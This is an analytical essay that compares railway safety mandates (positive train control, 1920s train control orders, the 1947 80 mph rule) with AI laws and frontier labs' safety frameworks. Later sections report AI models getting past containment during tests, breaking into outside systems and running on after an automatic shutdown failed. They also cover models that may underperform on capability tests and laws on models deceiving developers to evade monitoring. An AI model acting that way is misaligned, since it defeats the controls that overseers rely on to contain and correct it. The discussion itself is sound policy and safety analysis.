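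Perhaps nobody could have built a national PTC system by 2015, or perhaps the railroads worked slowly because they expected Congress to extend the deadline. The order in which the railroads finished offers some evidence about which explanation is right.

By mid-2018, the large freight railroads were far ahead of the passenger railroads in installing PTC, which suggests that stalling was not the main cause of the missed deadlines. The freight railroads had reason to stall, because they expected little or no business benefit from the version of PTC they were installing, and they had the political influence to get the deadline changed. The passenger railroads had less money and less influence with suppliers.

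The five railroads that expected to be on time in 2015 mostly had an easier task. Four had avoided the large freight railroads' system, whose server was unfinished. Two of the five, TriMet and the Portland and Western in Oregon, shared a 15-mile commuter line, and TriMet paid for the work on both companies' parts. Even this group was too optimistic. Caltrain, near San Francisco, had expected to equip its own tracks and trains by the end of 2015. By June 2018 it had installed less than 90% of its equipment, and the FRA thought it might not qualify for more time.

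The four largest freight railroads make a better comparison, because they used the same system and much the same suppliers. In mid-2018 the FRA expected BNSF and Union Pacific to have PTC fully installed by the end of the year, but not CSX or Norfolk Southern. So the companies' own decisions or circumstances must have mattered by then. BNSF had a head start, because it had an earlier version of the system. CSX showed little sign of holding back money, since by the end of 2016 it had spent 75% of its expected total, close to Union Pacific's 79%.

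The early years look more like deliberate delay. In 2011, three years after the law passed, freight railroads had fully or partly equipped only 2,623 of about 23,000 locomotives. They then equipped about 3,500 a year until the end of 2014, when meeting the deadline would have required about 5,100 a year. But equipping more locomotives would not have helped much without working software, and companies that wanted to delay are unlikely to have put up 10,000 radio poles before getting permission.

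Several railroads told GAO that an extension would not change their schedules. They may have been working as fast as they could, or they may never have taken the 2015 deadline seriously.

The evidence suggests that most railroads could not have met the deadline, at least from about 2012. Stalling probably added to the delay, but nobody can say how much. Much of the difficulty was avoidable. Congress set the deadline before the components existed and left commuter railroads to find much of the money themselves, and federal agencies discovered the problem with the radio poles only five years into the programme.

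The deadline helped even though railroads missed it, because they deployed radio-based train control across the country only after Congress set a date. But people died in crashes during the extra years. Fatal crashes in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018 happened where railroads were still installing PTC.

### The dates in AI law

Legislators have now set dates for AI developers too, and have already postponed several of them. This was the position in early December 2026:

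| Duty | Original date | Current date | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI models | August 2025, with full enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged | – |
| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Standards, guidance and national authorities were late |
| EU: high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The same |
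| EU: marking AI-generated output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Time to adapt without disrupting the market |
| California: SB 53 | January 2026 | Unchanged | – |
| New York: RAISE Act | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Came with a rewrite of the law |

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's guide, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery.

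The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. *AI Act* (2026), a European Parliament press release, reports that members approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties was due to start. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, reports a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those built into products.

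The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that the technical standards and official guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive. Like the American railroads, developers had to meet requirements before the tools for doing so were ready, and the regulators were not ready either. In Europe, though, the institutions responsible for the law had caused much of the delay.

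Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic. Whether or not she is right about the demands, postponing the deadline does not produce the missing standards. Under the amendment, the Commission is supposed to have the standards and other supporting measures ready in time, but if they are late again, companies could make the same case for another postponement in 2027.

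Most of this matters more to companies that build hiring or medical software than to frontier labs. The labs' main duties under the Act cover general-purpose models, and the law firm Steptoe confirms in its briefing *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendment did not defer them. All developers of such models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office was due to gain its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication.

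A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, about two months late, sets out how developers can meet these duties. For the most powerful models, it calls for a safety framework and gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data or training a model to refuse some requests. Developers may rely on the code, but the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because following one does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied.

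The EU gave companies four extra months to start marking the output of systems already on the market. OpenAI announced its text watermark during that time. The extension seems to have done little harm, since it was short and companies already knew how to comply.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

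New York's law changed much more. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) would have required "appropriate safeguards" against large-scale deaths or injuries, and barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers reportedly agreed to pass changes she wanted. The signed text set an effective date of 19 March 2026, which Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026) still shows.

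The replacement dropped the requirement for appropriate safeguards and the ban on deployment, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Its safety framework provisions use the same language as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York delayed its law by nine months and weakened it considerably, whereas Congress gave railroads more time but still made them install PTC.

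New York is setting up its regulator only shortly before the law takes effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September. The office opened its registration portal in November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers will pay the office's costs, which may help it grow.

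Railroads needed the FRA to certify their systems, so a shortage of staff there could slow reviews and delay installation. AI developers in New York will not need approval before they release a model. They can file their documents on time even if the office has too few people to check whether the contents are true.

### Do these laws require an alignment technique?

None of these AI laws requires a particular alignment technique. The American rail law did not require a particular technology either, but it did require PTC to prevent four kinds of accident. The California and New York laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report when something goes wrong.

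New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers some problems that alignment techniques are meant to solve. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk that a model gets around human oversight inside the company. They must also report within 72 hours if a model deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But the Act does not require them to use chain-of-thought monitoring or any other method that might detect the deception.

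The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, is closer to the rail law. It applies from December 2026. If a system could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have adequate safeguards. Developers can choose the method, and the EU mentions refusal training and content filters as possibilities. It considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

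*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The history of PTC gives this view some support, since Congress ran into problems by requiring a system that was not yet ready. But it also shows that a law can require a result without preventing the technology from changing.

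The harder problem is checking the result. An inspector can run a train towards a red signal and see whether it stops, and a tester can ask a model for a forbidden image. No comparable test can rule out that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Lawmakers could set required results for narrow kinds of harmful output now, but they could not yet write an enforceable rule that a model must be aligned.

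A disclosure law can still make a technique compulsory for a developer that has promised to use it. New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A lab whose framework committed it to running classifiers on every answer could not quietly switch them off to save money. But it could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab that had promised only "appropriate mitigations" could switch the classifiers off without changing its framework, so the law gives labs some reason to keep their promises vague.

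## Rules that apply above a threshold, and how firms stay below it

A lab's safety framework usually calls for its strictest safeguards only when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. American railroads have been under a similar rule since 1947, when their regulator required automatic protection for trains running at 80 mph or more. Railroads could comply by installing the equipment or by limiting their trains to 79 mph.

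### The orders of the 1920s

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railroads, had first tried naming the companies that had to act. In June 1922 it ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train stop or train control by the start of 1925. A train stop halts a train at a danger signal, while train control can also hold it to a speed limit. According to Railway Signal Engineer's *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C* (1922), the list consisted of railroads with yearly revenues of $25m or more. Each had to equip one division, the stretch of main line over which a passenger locomotive normally worked.

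The $25m revenue cutoff was also a threshold, but no railroad would turn away business to get below it. Instead, the companies argued to the Commission that the devices were not ready and that the money would do more good spent on ordinary signals or on bridges at road crossings.

The Commission replied with results from three lines that already had the equipment, where it had worked properly in 659,043 of 659,875 operations. But nearly all of those operations took place at clear signals, where the device did not need to act. On the roughly 3,000 occasions when it should have restrained a train, it wrongly indicated safety 15 times, or about once in 200. This was much better than no device, though the railroads had some reason to say it needed more work. The Commission blamed them for that, saying "the art would have been far advanced today" if they had acted when a federal board recommended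 train control in 1911.

In January 1924 the Commission added 45 railroads and told 47 of the original 49 to equip a second division, as *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* (1924) reports. Two months later, 88 companies petitioned against the orders. *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924) reports that they won a suspension in July for 42 of the new railroads; the Commission had already excused the other three. The Commission also allowed an alert driver to override a train stop and carry on past the signal, a weakness that AWS later had in Britain.

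Commissioner Esch dissented because he thought the override defeated the purpose of the device. Commissioner McManamy replied that investigators had traced no collisions to the override. He also doubted that train control was the most urgent need. Of 172 collisions investigated between 1921 and 1923, only 34 happened because somebody failed to observe a signal. About half of the country's passenger routes had no block signals, which keep trains in separate sections of track.

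By the start of 1928 the railroads had spent about $22.4m on the train control that the Interstate Commerce Commission had ordered, according to the trade magazine Railway Signaling. On 26 November that year, the Commission decided to order no more train control for the time being (date from the catalogue entry for its *Train-control devices*, 1928). A trade editorial, *The Year 1928 in Retrospect and the Outlook for 1929*, supposed that the Commission thought its orders had already forced the technology to develop. The editorial warned railroads to improve protection on their busy lines anyway if they wanted to avoid new orders.

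### Naperville and the 80 mph rule

On 25 April 1946, a passenger train called the Advance Flyer made an unscheduled stop at Naperville, Illinois. The Exposition Flyer, following on the same track, passed a signal and ran into the back of the stopped train, killing 45 people. Both trains belonged to the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad (the Burlington). Less than four weeks later, the Commission opened an inquiry into signalling on fast lines.

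On 17 June 1947, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) issued an order requiring railroads to have block signalling wherever passenger trains ran at 60 mph or more, or freight trains at 50 mph or more (*Signaling Order Issued by ICC*, 1947). Wherever any train ran at 80 mph or more, they also had to install a train stop, train control or continuous cab signals, which use a display in the cab to show the driver the state of the line. Railroads had to comply by the end of 1952 at the latest. At existing speeds, the 80 mph rule would have required new equipment on 27,156 miles of track.

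The Commission knew that railroads could avoid the order, and wrote in its report that any company could make it inapplicable "by making appropriate reductions in the speeds of its trains". Commissioner Mitchell said it was up to the railroads to choose between new equipment and lower speeds.

### What it cost to run at 79

The main cost of slowing down was time. A train that covers d miles at 79 mph instead of a higher speed V loses

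60 × d × (1/79 − 1/V) minutes

or about 5.6 seconds a mile if V is 90 mph. The Burlington's vice-president, H. C. Murphy, testified that its Denver Zephyr could safely do 90 mph on 85% of the 440 miles between Lincoln and Denver. Over those 374 miles, a limit of 79 mph would cost about 35 minutes.

The two sides disagreed about how much time the train would lose by staying below the threshold. According to *I.C.C. Holds Signal Hearing* (1947), the Commission's staff had studied station records and thought it need lose only 21 minutes. Murphy wanted an hour and a half, based on a top speed of 75 mph and an allowance for delays. Commissioner Patterson eventually accepted about an hour. The Santa Fe had tested the effect by holding its *El Capitan* to 79 mph from Chicago to Los Angeles, and the train arrived 2 hours and 17 minutes late. Patterson suggested that such trains could leave Chicago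 earlier. The railroads' passenger managers said they had chosen the departure times to suit business travellers, connections and the mail.

The Missouri Pacific ran one fast train a day in each direction between St Louis and Denver, the *Colorado Eagle*. The railroad estimated that the equipment needed to maintain the train's speed as far as Pueblo would cost between $1.4m and $2.9m, according to Railway Signaling's *Railroads Request Relief From the I.C.C. Signal Order* (1947). If the equipment lasted 20 years, it would serve 14,600 runs, at a cost of about $96 to $199 per run before interest and maintenance. With ten fast trains a day in each direction, the cost per run would fall to roughly a tenth of that, plus the cost of equipping the extra locomotives.

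Slowing down could also be expensive. The Missouri Pacific had little time to clean and service the *Colorado Eagle* between trips, and warned that a slower schedule might force it to buy a second set of carriages.

This arithmetic suggests that railroads would equip lines with many fast trains and resist doing so on lines with few, which is what several of them proposed at the hearing:

| Railroad | Where it planned to install equipment | Where it asked to exceed 80 mph without it |
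|---|---|---|
| Burlington | Chicago to St Paul and Chicago to Omaha | Lincoln to Denver, for the Denver Zephyrs |
| Union Pacific | Omaha to Ogden, 993 miles | Three routes totalling 1,354 miles, each with one streamlined train a day in each direction |
| Santa Fe | The routes of its fastest trains between Chicago and Los Angeles | Several lines within California |

The Santa Fe's plans show how much a company could save by installing train stops on some lines and reducing speeds on others. Putting train stops on all 6,188 miles where its trains exceeded the limit, and on about 1,200 locomotives, would have cost $8.2m, and full train control $32.1m. The company proposed to install train stops on about 2,600 miles and 219 locomotives for $2.65m, and to reduce speeds on other lines where practical.

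The number of miles of railroad that slowed down is harder to establish. In the online forum discussion *79MPH, Signaling, and 1947. Anyone know the story?*, Hadid writes that in most cases railroads cut passenger speeds because passenger trains earned too little to justify the equipment. That agrees with the arithmetic, but it is an enthusiast's summary, not a count.

### Was a train at 79 mph safe enough?

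Slowing a train from 90 to 79 mph reduces its energy, and so roughly its stopping distance, by about 23%, which is a real gain in safety. Slowing it from 80 to 79 mph reduces them by only 2.5% but had the same legal effect. In both cases, the slower train has nothing to stop it if the driver misses a signal.

Railroad managers made a similar point for their own purposes. J. W. Corbett of the Southern Pacific testified that a train stop added no more safety above 80 mph than below it. Patterson replied that perhaps the Commission should have set the limit at 60.

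The managers also argued that their fast trains had excellent records. The Santa Fe's streamlined trains had run 34.5 million miles in about ten and a half years with one reportable collision, when a piledriver on the next track swung into a train's path. The Burlington's Zephyrs had run over 30 million miles without hitting another train. But that count left out the Exposition Flyer, a Burlington train that was not a Zephyr and had killed 45 people the year before.

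The 80 mph limit long outlasted the trains it was written for. According to *Positive Train Control Systems* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2009), intercity passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, and the Commission let railroads remove many of their older train control systems. But Federal Railroad Administration regulations (2014) still required a train stop, train control or cab signals at 80 mph or more until the end of 2015, and generally positive train control after that. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still carried the 80 mph wording in 2026.

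In 2008, Congress mandated positive train control (PTC) on lines according to the traffic they carried rather than their speed, so a railroad could not avoid the mandate by running slower trains. It would have had to stop carrying that traffic, as several large railroads threatened to do in 2015.

### The cheaper way to comply

A firm can comply with a rule that applies above a measurable threshold either by paying for the safeguard or by staying below the threshold and giving up whatever it would have gained by exceeding it. A firm that cares only about cost will choose whichever costs less.

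Slowing a train to stay below the threshold is sensible if the extra speed is worth less to its owner and passengers than the safety equipment would cost. The rule has then reduced some of the danger without anyone buying equipment. It works badly when a firm can get below the threshold without becoming much safer, as when a train slows from 80 to 79 mph.

Firms can also try to change the rule or dispute the measurement. The railroads did both in 1947, but they needed the Commission's consent. An AI lab can revise its own safety framework without anyone's consent, although some AI laws now require it to publish the changes.

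### How capability thresholds work

An AI lab's safety framework starts with a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model might help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, carry out major cyberattacks, or do AI research well enough to speed up the development of more capable models. For each risk, the lab describes a dangerous level of ability and the safeguards a model at that level would need. These are usually protection against misuse, such as classifiers that block harmful answers, and security against theft of the model's weights.

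During development, the lab tests the model for these abilities. It may give the model expert questions or long practical tasks, or compare how well novices plan an experiment with and without the model's help. Because tests are imperfect and models improve between them, labs often set a warning level below the threshold. If the model reaches that level, the lab tests more thoroughly or prepares the safeguards.

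Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. This limit was much stricter than the one in the 1947 order. A railroad that could not afford train control could still run its trains at 79 mph, which added an hour or two to a long journey. A lab that paused while its competitors continued could lose most of its business.

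A lab has few easy ways to keep a model's real ability just below a threshold. It can remove dangerous biology from the training text, for example, but it is hard to make a model excellent at programming and poor at hacking. It is much easier to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision of the policy at Anthropic, has described how people at a lab come under pressure to declare that a model lacks a dangerous capability when finding it would oblige the lab to stop.

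This can affect the result even if nobody lies. Staff must decide how long to test, how much help to give the model and how to interpret a borderline score, and they can lean slightly towards the convenient answer each time. The Burlington and the Commission reached very different figures for one train's delay, even though a railway timetable is easier to assess than a model.

### The pause commitments of 2026

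In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause on its own. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had proved too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed some of the thresholds. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. A single company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced states. And if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

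Other labs had already made their commitments depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presented its recommended security levels as advice for the whole industry, because one company's precautions would achieve little if others did not take them.

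In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. But the framework's thresholds depended on whether the model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous model could fall below them if someone else had already released a similar one. The railway equivalent would be exempting a train from the 80 mph rule because a competitor's train already ran that fast.

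### Were the thresholds premature, or did they give way?

One explanation of these changes is that labs set the thresholds before anyone knew how to measure them. In support of this, Anthropic ran classifiers on Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A company looking only for excuses would more likely have treated the unclear result as a pass.

The other explanation is that firms relaxed their commitments once these began to constrain them. Anthropic could afford the extra computing for its classifiers, but a pause would have cost far more, and it removed its commitment to pause.

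Poor measurement is a good reason to replace sharp thresholds with broader risk reports, but a much weaker reason to give up pausing, because a lab that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous could just as well pause earlier. The argument about competitors, which concerns what a lab would lose by pausing alone and how little that would achieve, seems to explain more of why Anthropic gave up the pause. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do no good, but the competition it describes already existed when it made the promise in 2023.

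An inspector with a watch can check a train's speed, but labs and legislators have no equally simple way to check a model's dangerous capabilities. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have needed better instructions or tools, or may have underperformed deliberately. It is therefore much easier for a lab to prove that a model is above a capability threshold than to prove that it is below.

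Lawmakers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a trigger that outsiders can check, as the Commission did with revenue in 1922. California's SB 53 uses revenue and the computing power used in training to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Both are easier to measure than a model's ability to help make a weapon, and a successful lab would find it expensive to stay below the thresholds. But both are only loosely related to danger, and a dangerous model could fall below the computing threshold if training methods come to need less computing power.

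## When accidents lead to mandates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. It can recommend safety measures but cannot order anyone to adopt them. Between 1969 and 2019 it investigated 154 accidents that positive train control (PTC) would have prevented, according to NTSB (2021). In February 2019 the board put the 50-year toll at 303 deaths, or about six a year, and 6,800 injuries, as CNN (2019) reported.

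Congress passed a national mandate after only one of these accidents, the Chatsworth crash of September 2008, which killed 25 people. What was different about Chatsworth?

### A crash and a bill

In February 1996, a commuter train collided with an Amtrak train near Silver Spring, Maryland, a few miles from Congress, killing three crew members and eight passengers. As in the later Chatsworth crash, the commuter train's crew had missed a signal. The NTSB recommended that CSX, which owned the track, install PTC, and closed the recommendation in January 2021, almost 25 years after the crash.

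Both crashes killed passengers, and both had an easily understood cause and the same proposed remedy. Chatsworth killed more than twice as many people and happened when Congress had nearly finished a bill requiring PTC.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (2008) traces the bill's progress. The law authorising the federal rail safety programmes had expired in 1998, so its replacement was ten years late. The House passed its version in October 2007 by 377 votes to 38. The Senate passed another without opposition on 1 August 2008, six weeks before the Chatsworth crash, and the U.S. Congress's *Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2008* (2008) shows that the Senate version already had a section on introducing PTC. Twelve days after the crash, the House approved a combined version. The Senate then passed it, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Passes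 Rail Safety and Amtrak Bills* (2008) quotes Senator Daniel Inouye thanking colleagues for "years of bipartisan effort".

Congress was already considering a mandate before the Chatsworth collision, but the collision may still have been decisive. The two chambers had not agreed on a text, and any unfinished bill would have lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2009.

Both chambers of Congress had also already voted for PTC despite unfavorable cost-benefit estimates. In the late 1990s an advisory committee estimated that PTC on the largest railroads would cost between $1.2 billion and $7.8 billion over 20 years and prevent between about $500 million and $850 million of accident losses. In 2005 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) again concluded that it could not justify a mandate on safety benefits alone. The votes followed serious accidents in 2004 and 2005 that had raised concern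 about rail safety.

The cause of the Chatsworth crash suggested other remedies besides PTC. Within days, investigators found that the driver had been sending text messages on duty, and less than a week after the crash California's regulator banned train crews from using mobile phones. The ban was cheap and fairly direct. PTC also became part of the response because its supporters had spent years getting it into a bill. The NTSB had kept PTC on its list of most wanted improvements since the list began in 1990.

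Congress could pass a law requiring PTC before anyone could buy a complete system, because it could name the technology, describe what it had to do and set a deadline. By February 2018, most railroads had still not finished implementing it. The NTSB had by then completed investigations of 22 more accidents that PTC could have prevented, in which 23 people died, its chairman told Congress (Sumwalt, 2018).

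### Armagh, Ladbroke Grove and Aldershot

Parliament acted almost as quickly after a disaster near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, in June 1889. A train full of families on a Sunday school outing stalled on a steep hill. The crew divided it so that the engine could take the front part up first. The train's brakes worked only on carriages connected to the engine, and the rear carriages rolled back down the hill into the train behind. Eighty people died, many of them children.

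Railways already had remedies for both parts of this accident. Under block working, staff may not send a train into a section of track until the previous train has left it. The Armagh staff had sent the second train after a fixed interval, without knowing whether the line was clear. Automatic continuous brakes, which come on in every carriage if a train divides, would have held the rear part on the hill. Government inspectors had for years urged companies to adopt both. Less than three months after the crash, Parliament passed a law that let the government require them on passenger railways. Many English main lines already had block working, so the law mostly affected companies that had fallen behind.

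On 5 October 1999, a local train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided almost head-on with an express. The crash and the fire that followed killed 31 people and injured more than 400. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Automatic train protection (ATP) would have stopped the local train, but its operator, Thames Trains, had considered fitting ATP and decided it cost too much.

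The case for an ATP mandate was at least as strong as that for a PTC mandate after Chatsworth in terms of deaths, victims, cause and remedy. But ministers had signed the regulations for the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) that summer, so they could answer demands for action by pointing to a rule already on its way. A partial measure can therefore weaken the political case for the full one as well as the economic case.

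Canadian investigators have a clear cause and a proven remedy, but no one died in their most recent case. Railway Supply's *TSB slams slow PTC infrastructure timeline after near-collision* (2026) describes the incident, which happened near Aldershot station in Ontario on 14 March 2024. The crew of a commuter train, preoccupied as they prepared to leave, did not notice a stop signal and believed that an oncoming train had already passed. Their train went through a switch onto the other train's track, and the two crews stopped about 549 feet apart, with 400 passengers on board.

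The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reported on the case in June 2026. It has made three recommendations on train control since 2000, and since 2023 it has investigated eight collisions or near-collisions in which crews did not follow a signal. The government expects to propose regulations in 2026 or 2027. The board called this response unsatisfactory and thinks the risk is unlikely to fall much before 2030, three decades after its first recommendation. American railroads will have been running positive train control (PTC) for ten years by then.

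| Accident | Deaths | Proposed remedy | Rules at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armagh, 1889 | 80 | Block working and automatic brakes, both in use elsewhere | Inspectors could only urge companies to adopt them | Law in under three months |
| Silver Spring, 1996 | 11 | PTC, under development | No national mandate close to passing | Recommendation to CSX, closed in 2021 |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | 31 | ATP, in use on some lines | TPWS regulations signed that summer | TPWS finished a year early; no ATP mandate |
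| Chatsworth, 2008 | 25 | PTC, in pilot projects | Bills requiring PTC passed by both chambers | Law in five weeks |
| Aldershot, 2024 | 0 | PTC, in full service in the US | Regulations under discussion | No mandate by June 2026 |

All five accidents had a clear cause, so that cannot explain why their results differed, though a mandate might be even less likely without one. Many deaths at once seem to matter, but Ladbroke Grove shows that they are not enough. Five accidents are too few to show much more. Chatsworth differs from Silver Spring in both the number of deaths and the state of the bill, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Only one of the 154 American accidents, Chatsworth, led to a national mandate, so it would be easy to find features that it had and most of the others lacked, whether or not those features mattered.

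If a mandate does need both a major crash and a bill that is nearly finished, the wait can be very long. Suppose major crashes happen at random λ times a year, and a suitable bill is close to passing for a fraction w of the time. The average wait for a crash that coincides with a bill is

1 / (λ × w) years

Suppose a major crash happens every 20 years on average, and a bill is ready a fifth of the time. The average wait for a mandate would then be 100 years. If supporters could keep a bill ready all the time, the wait would fall to 20 years. A legislature does not need a bill in advance if it can write a good law within a few weeks of a crash, but that is hard to do for an unfamiliar technology, and public attention may not last much longer.

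### Focusing events

Political scientists call accidents like these focusing events. John Kingdon, who popularised the term, argued that policy changes when three things come together: a problem that people have noticed, a worked-out proposal, and politicians willing to act. He called this brief opportunity a policy window. A disaster gets the problem noticed and sometimes makes politicians willing to act, but the proposal usually has to exist already.

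The political scientist Thomas Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster* by comparing the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Oil spills influenced policy much more than nuclear accidents did. Mowl, summarizing Birkland's work, explains that an oil spill gives groups that already want change a powerful image and more bargaining power. The damage from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was harder to see. Experts described it in probabilities, and the accident's technical causes were complicated. Opponents of nuclear power used the accident as a rallying cry. The American nuclear regulator tightened its safety requirements afterwards, so Mowl goes too far in concluding that the accident had no real effect on policy. It is fairer to say that experts and regulators learned from it while the wider political argument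 changed less.

Disasters can also lead to the wrong reforms. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland describes how the terrorist attacks of September 2001 created pressure to "do something", and Congress moved the federal emergency agency into a new Department of Homeland Security. He thinks the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well and gave no reason for the move. The agency then concentrated on terrorism and became worse at handling natural disasters, as the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 showed. He accepts that the agency was in decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed any organisation.

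Similarly, the Clapham inquiry supported ATP, which could not have prevented that crash. People who have waited years to promote a measure will use whichever disaster comes along, so a reform that follows an accident may do little to prevent another like it.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

AI companies had several accidents of their own in 2026. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest model intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the breach as only one of two reasons, along with early evidence that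 Astra, an upcoming model, might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

The next incident led to a broader pause. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

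OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that this argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, testing and the use of tools for all its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a new run with more work on alignment.

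OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company now uses. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, groups them by stage.

- During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. Its strongest models work in teams to look for ways out. Software monitors everything the frontier models produce, and stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.
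- Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, it must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it. At this stage the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour.
- Before release, the model goes through further tests, by outsiders as well in the case of the most capable models. After release, OpenAI also looks for patterns of misuse across accounts.

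A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own program has no stop function. If this system had been working in September, and the alert and human response had taken just as long, the model would have run for about 19 minutes after first reaching the internet instead of almost three hours. Most of those 19 minutes would have passed before the alert, so faster detection would now help more than a faster stop.

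Most of these measures contain or monitor a model, and fewer change what it tries to do. OpenAI says this is because research has not yet advanced enough for alignment alone to prevent harm. The incidents still seem to have increased the use of some alignment techniques. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that OpenAI began monitoring everything Astra does, including its chain of thought, and made an alignment test compulsory before wider use inside the company. Monitoring is a natural response to an accident like this because it is meant to help staff notice sooner. It is much harder to say which change in training would have prevented the model from trying.

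### Is a company's own change like a mandate?

OpenAI changed its practice within weeks, after incidents in which nobody died, while Canadian railways still had no mandate two years after Aldershot. OpenAI had an easier task because it controls both its models and the computers they run on, and it can change software without fitting equipment to thousands of trains.

The main advantage of a voluntary change is speed, and its main weakness is that the company can reverse it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders "can approve or reject" them, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, acknowledges that some of the company's practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could drop those practices if they became too expensive.

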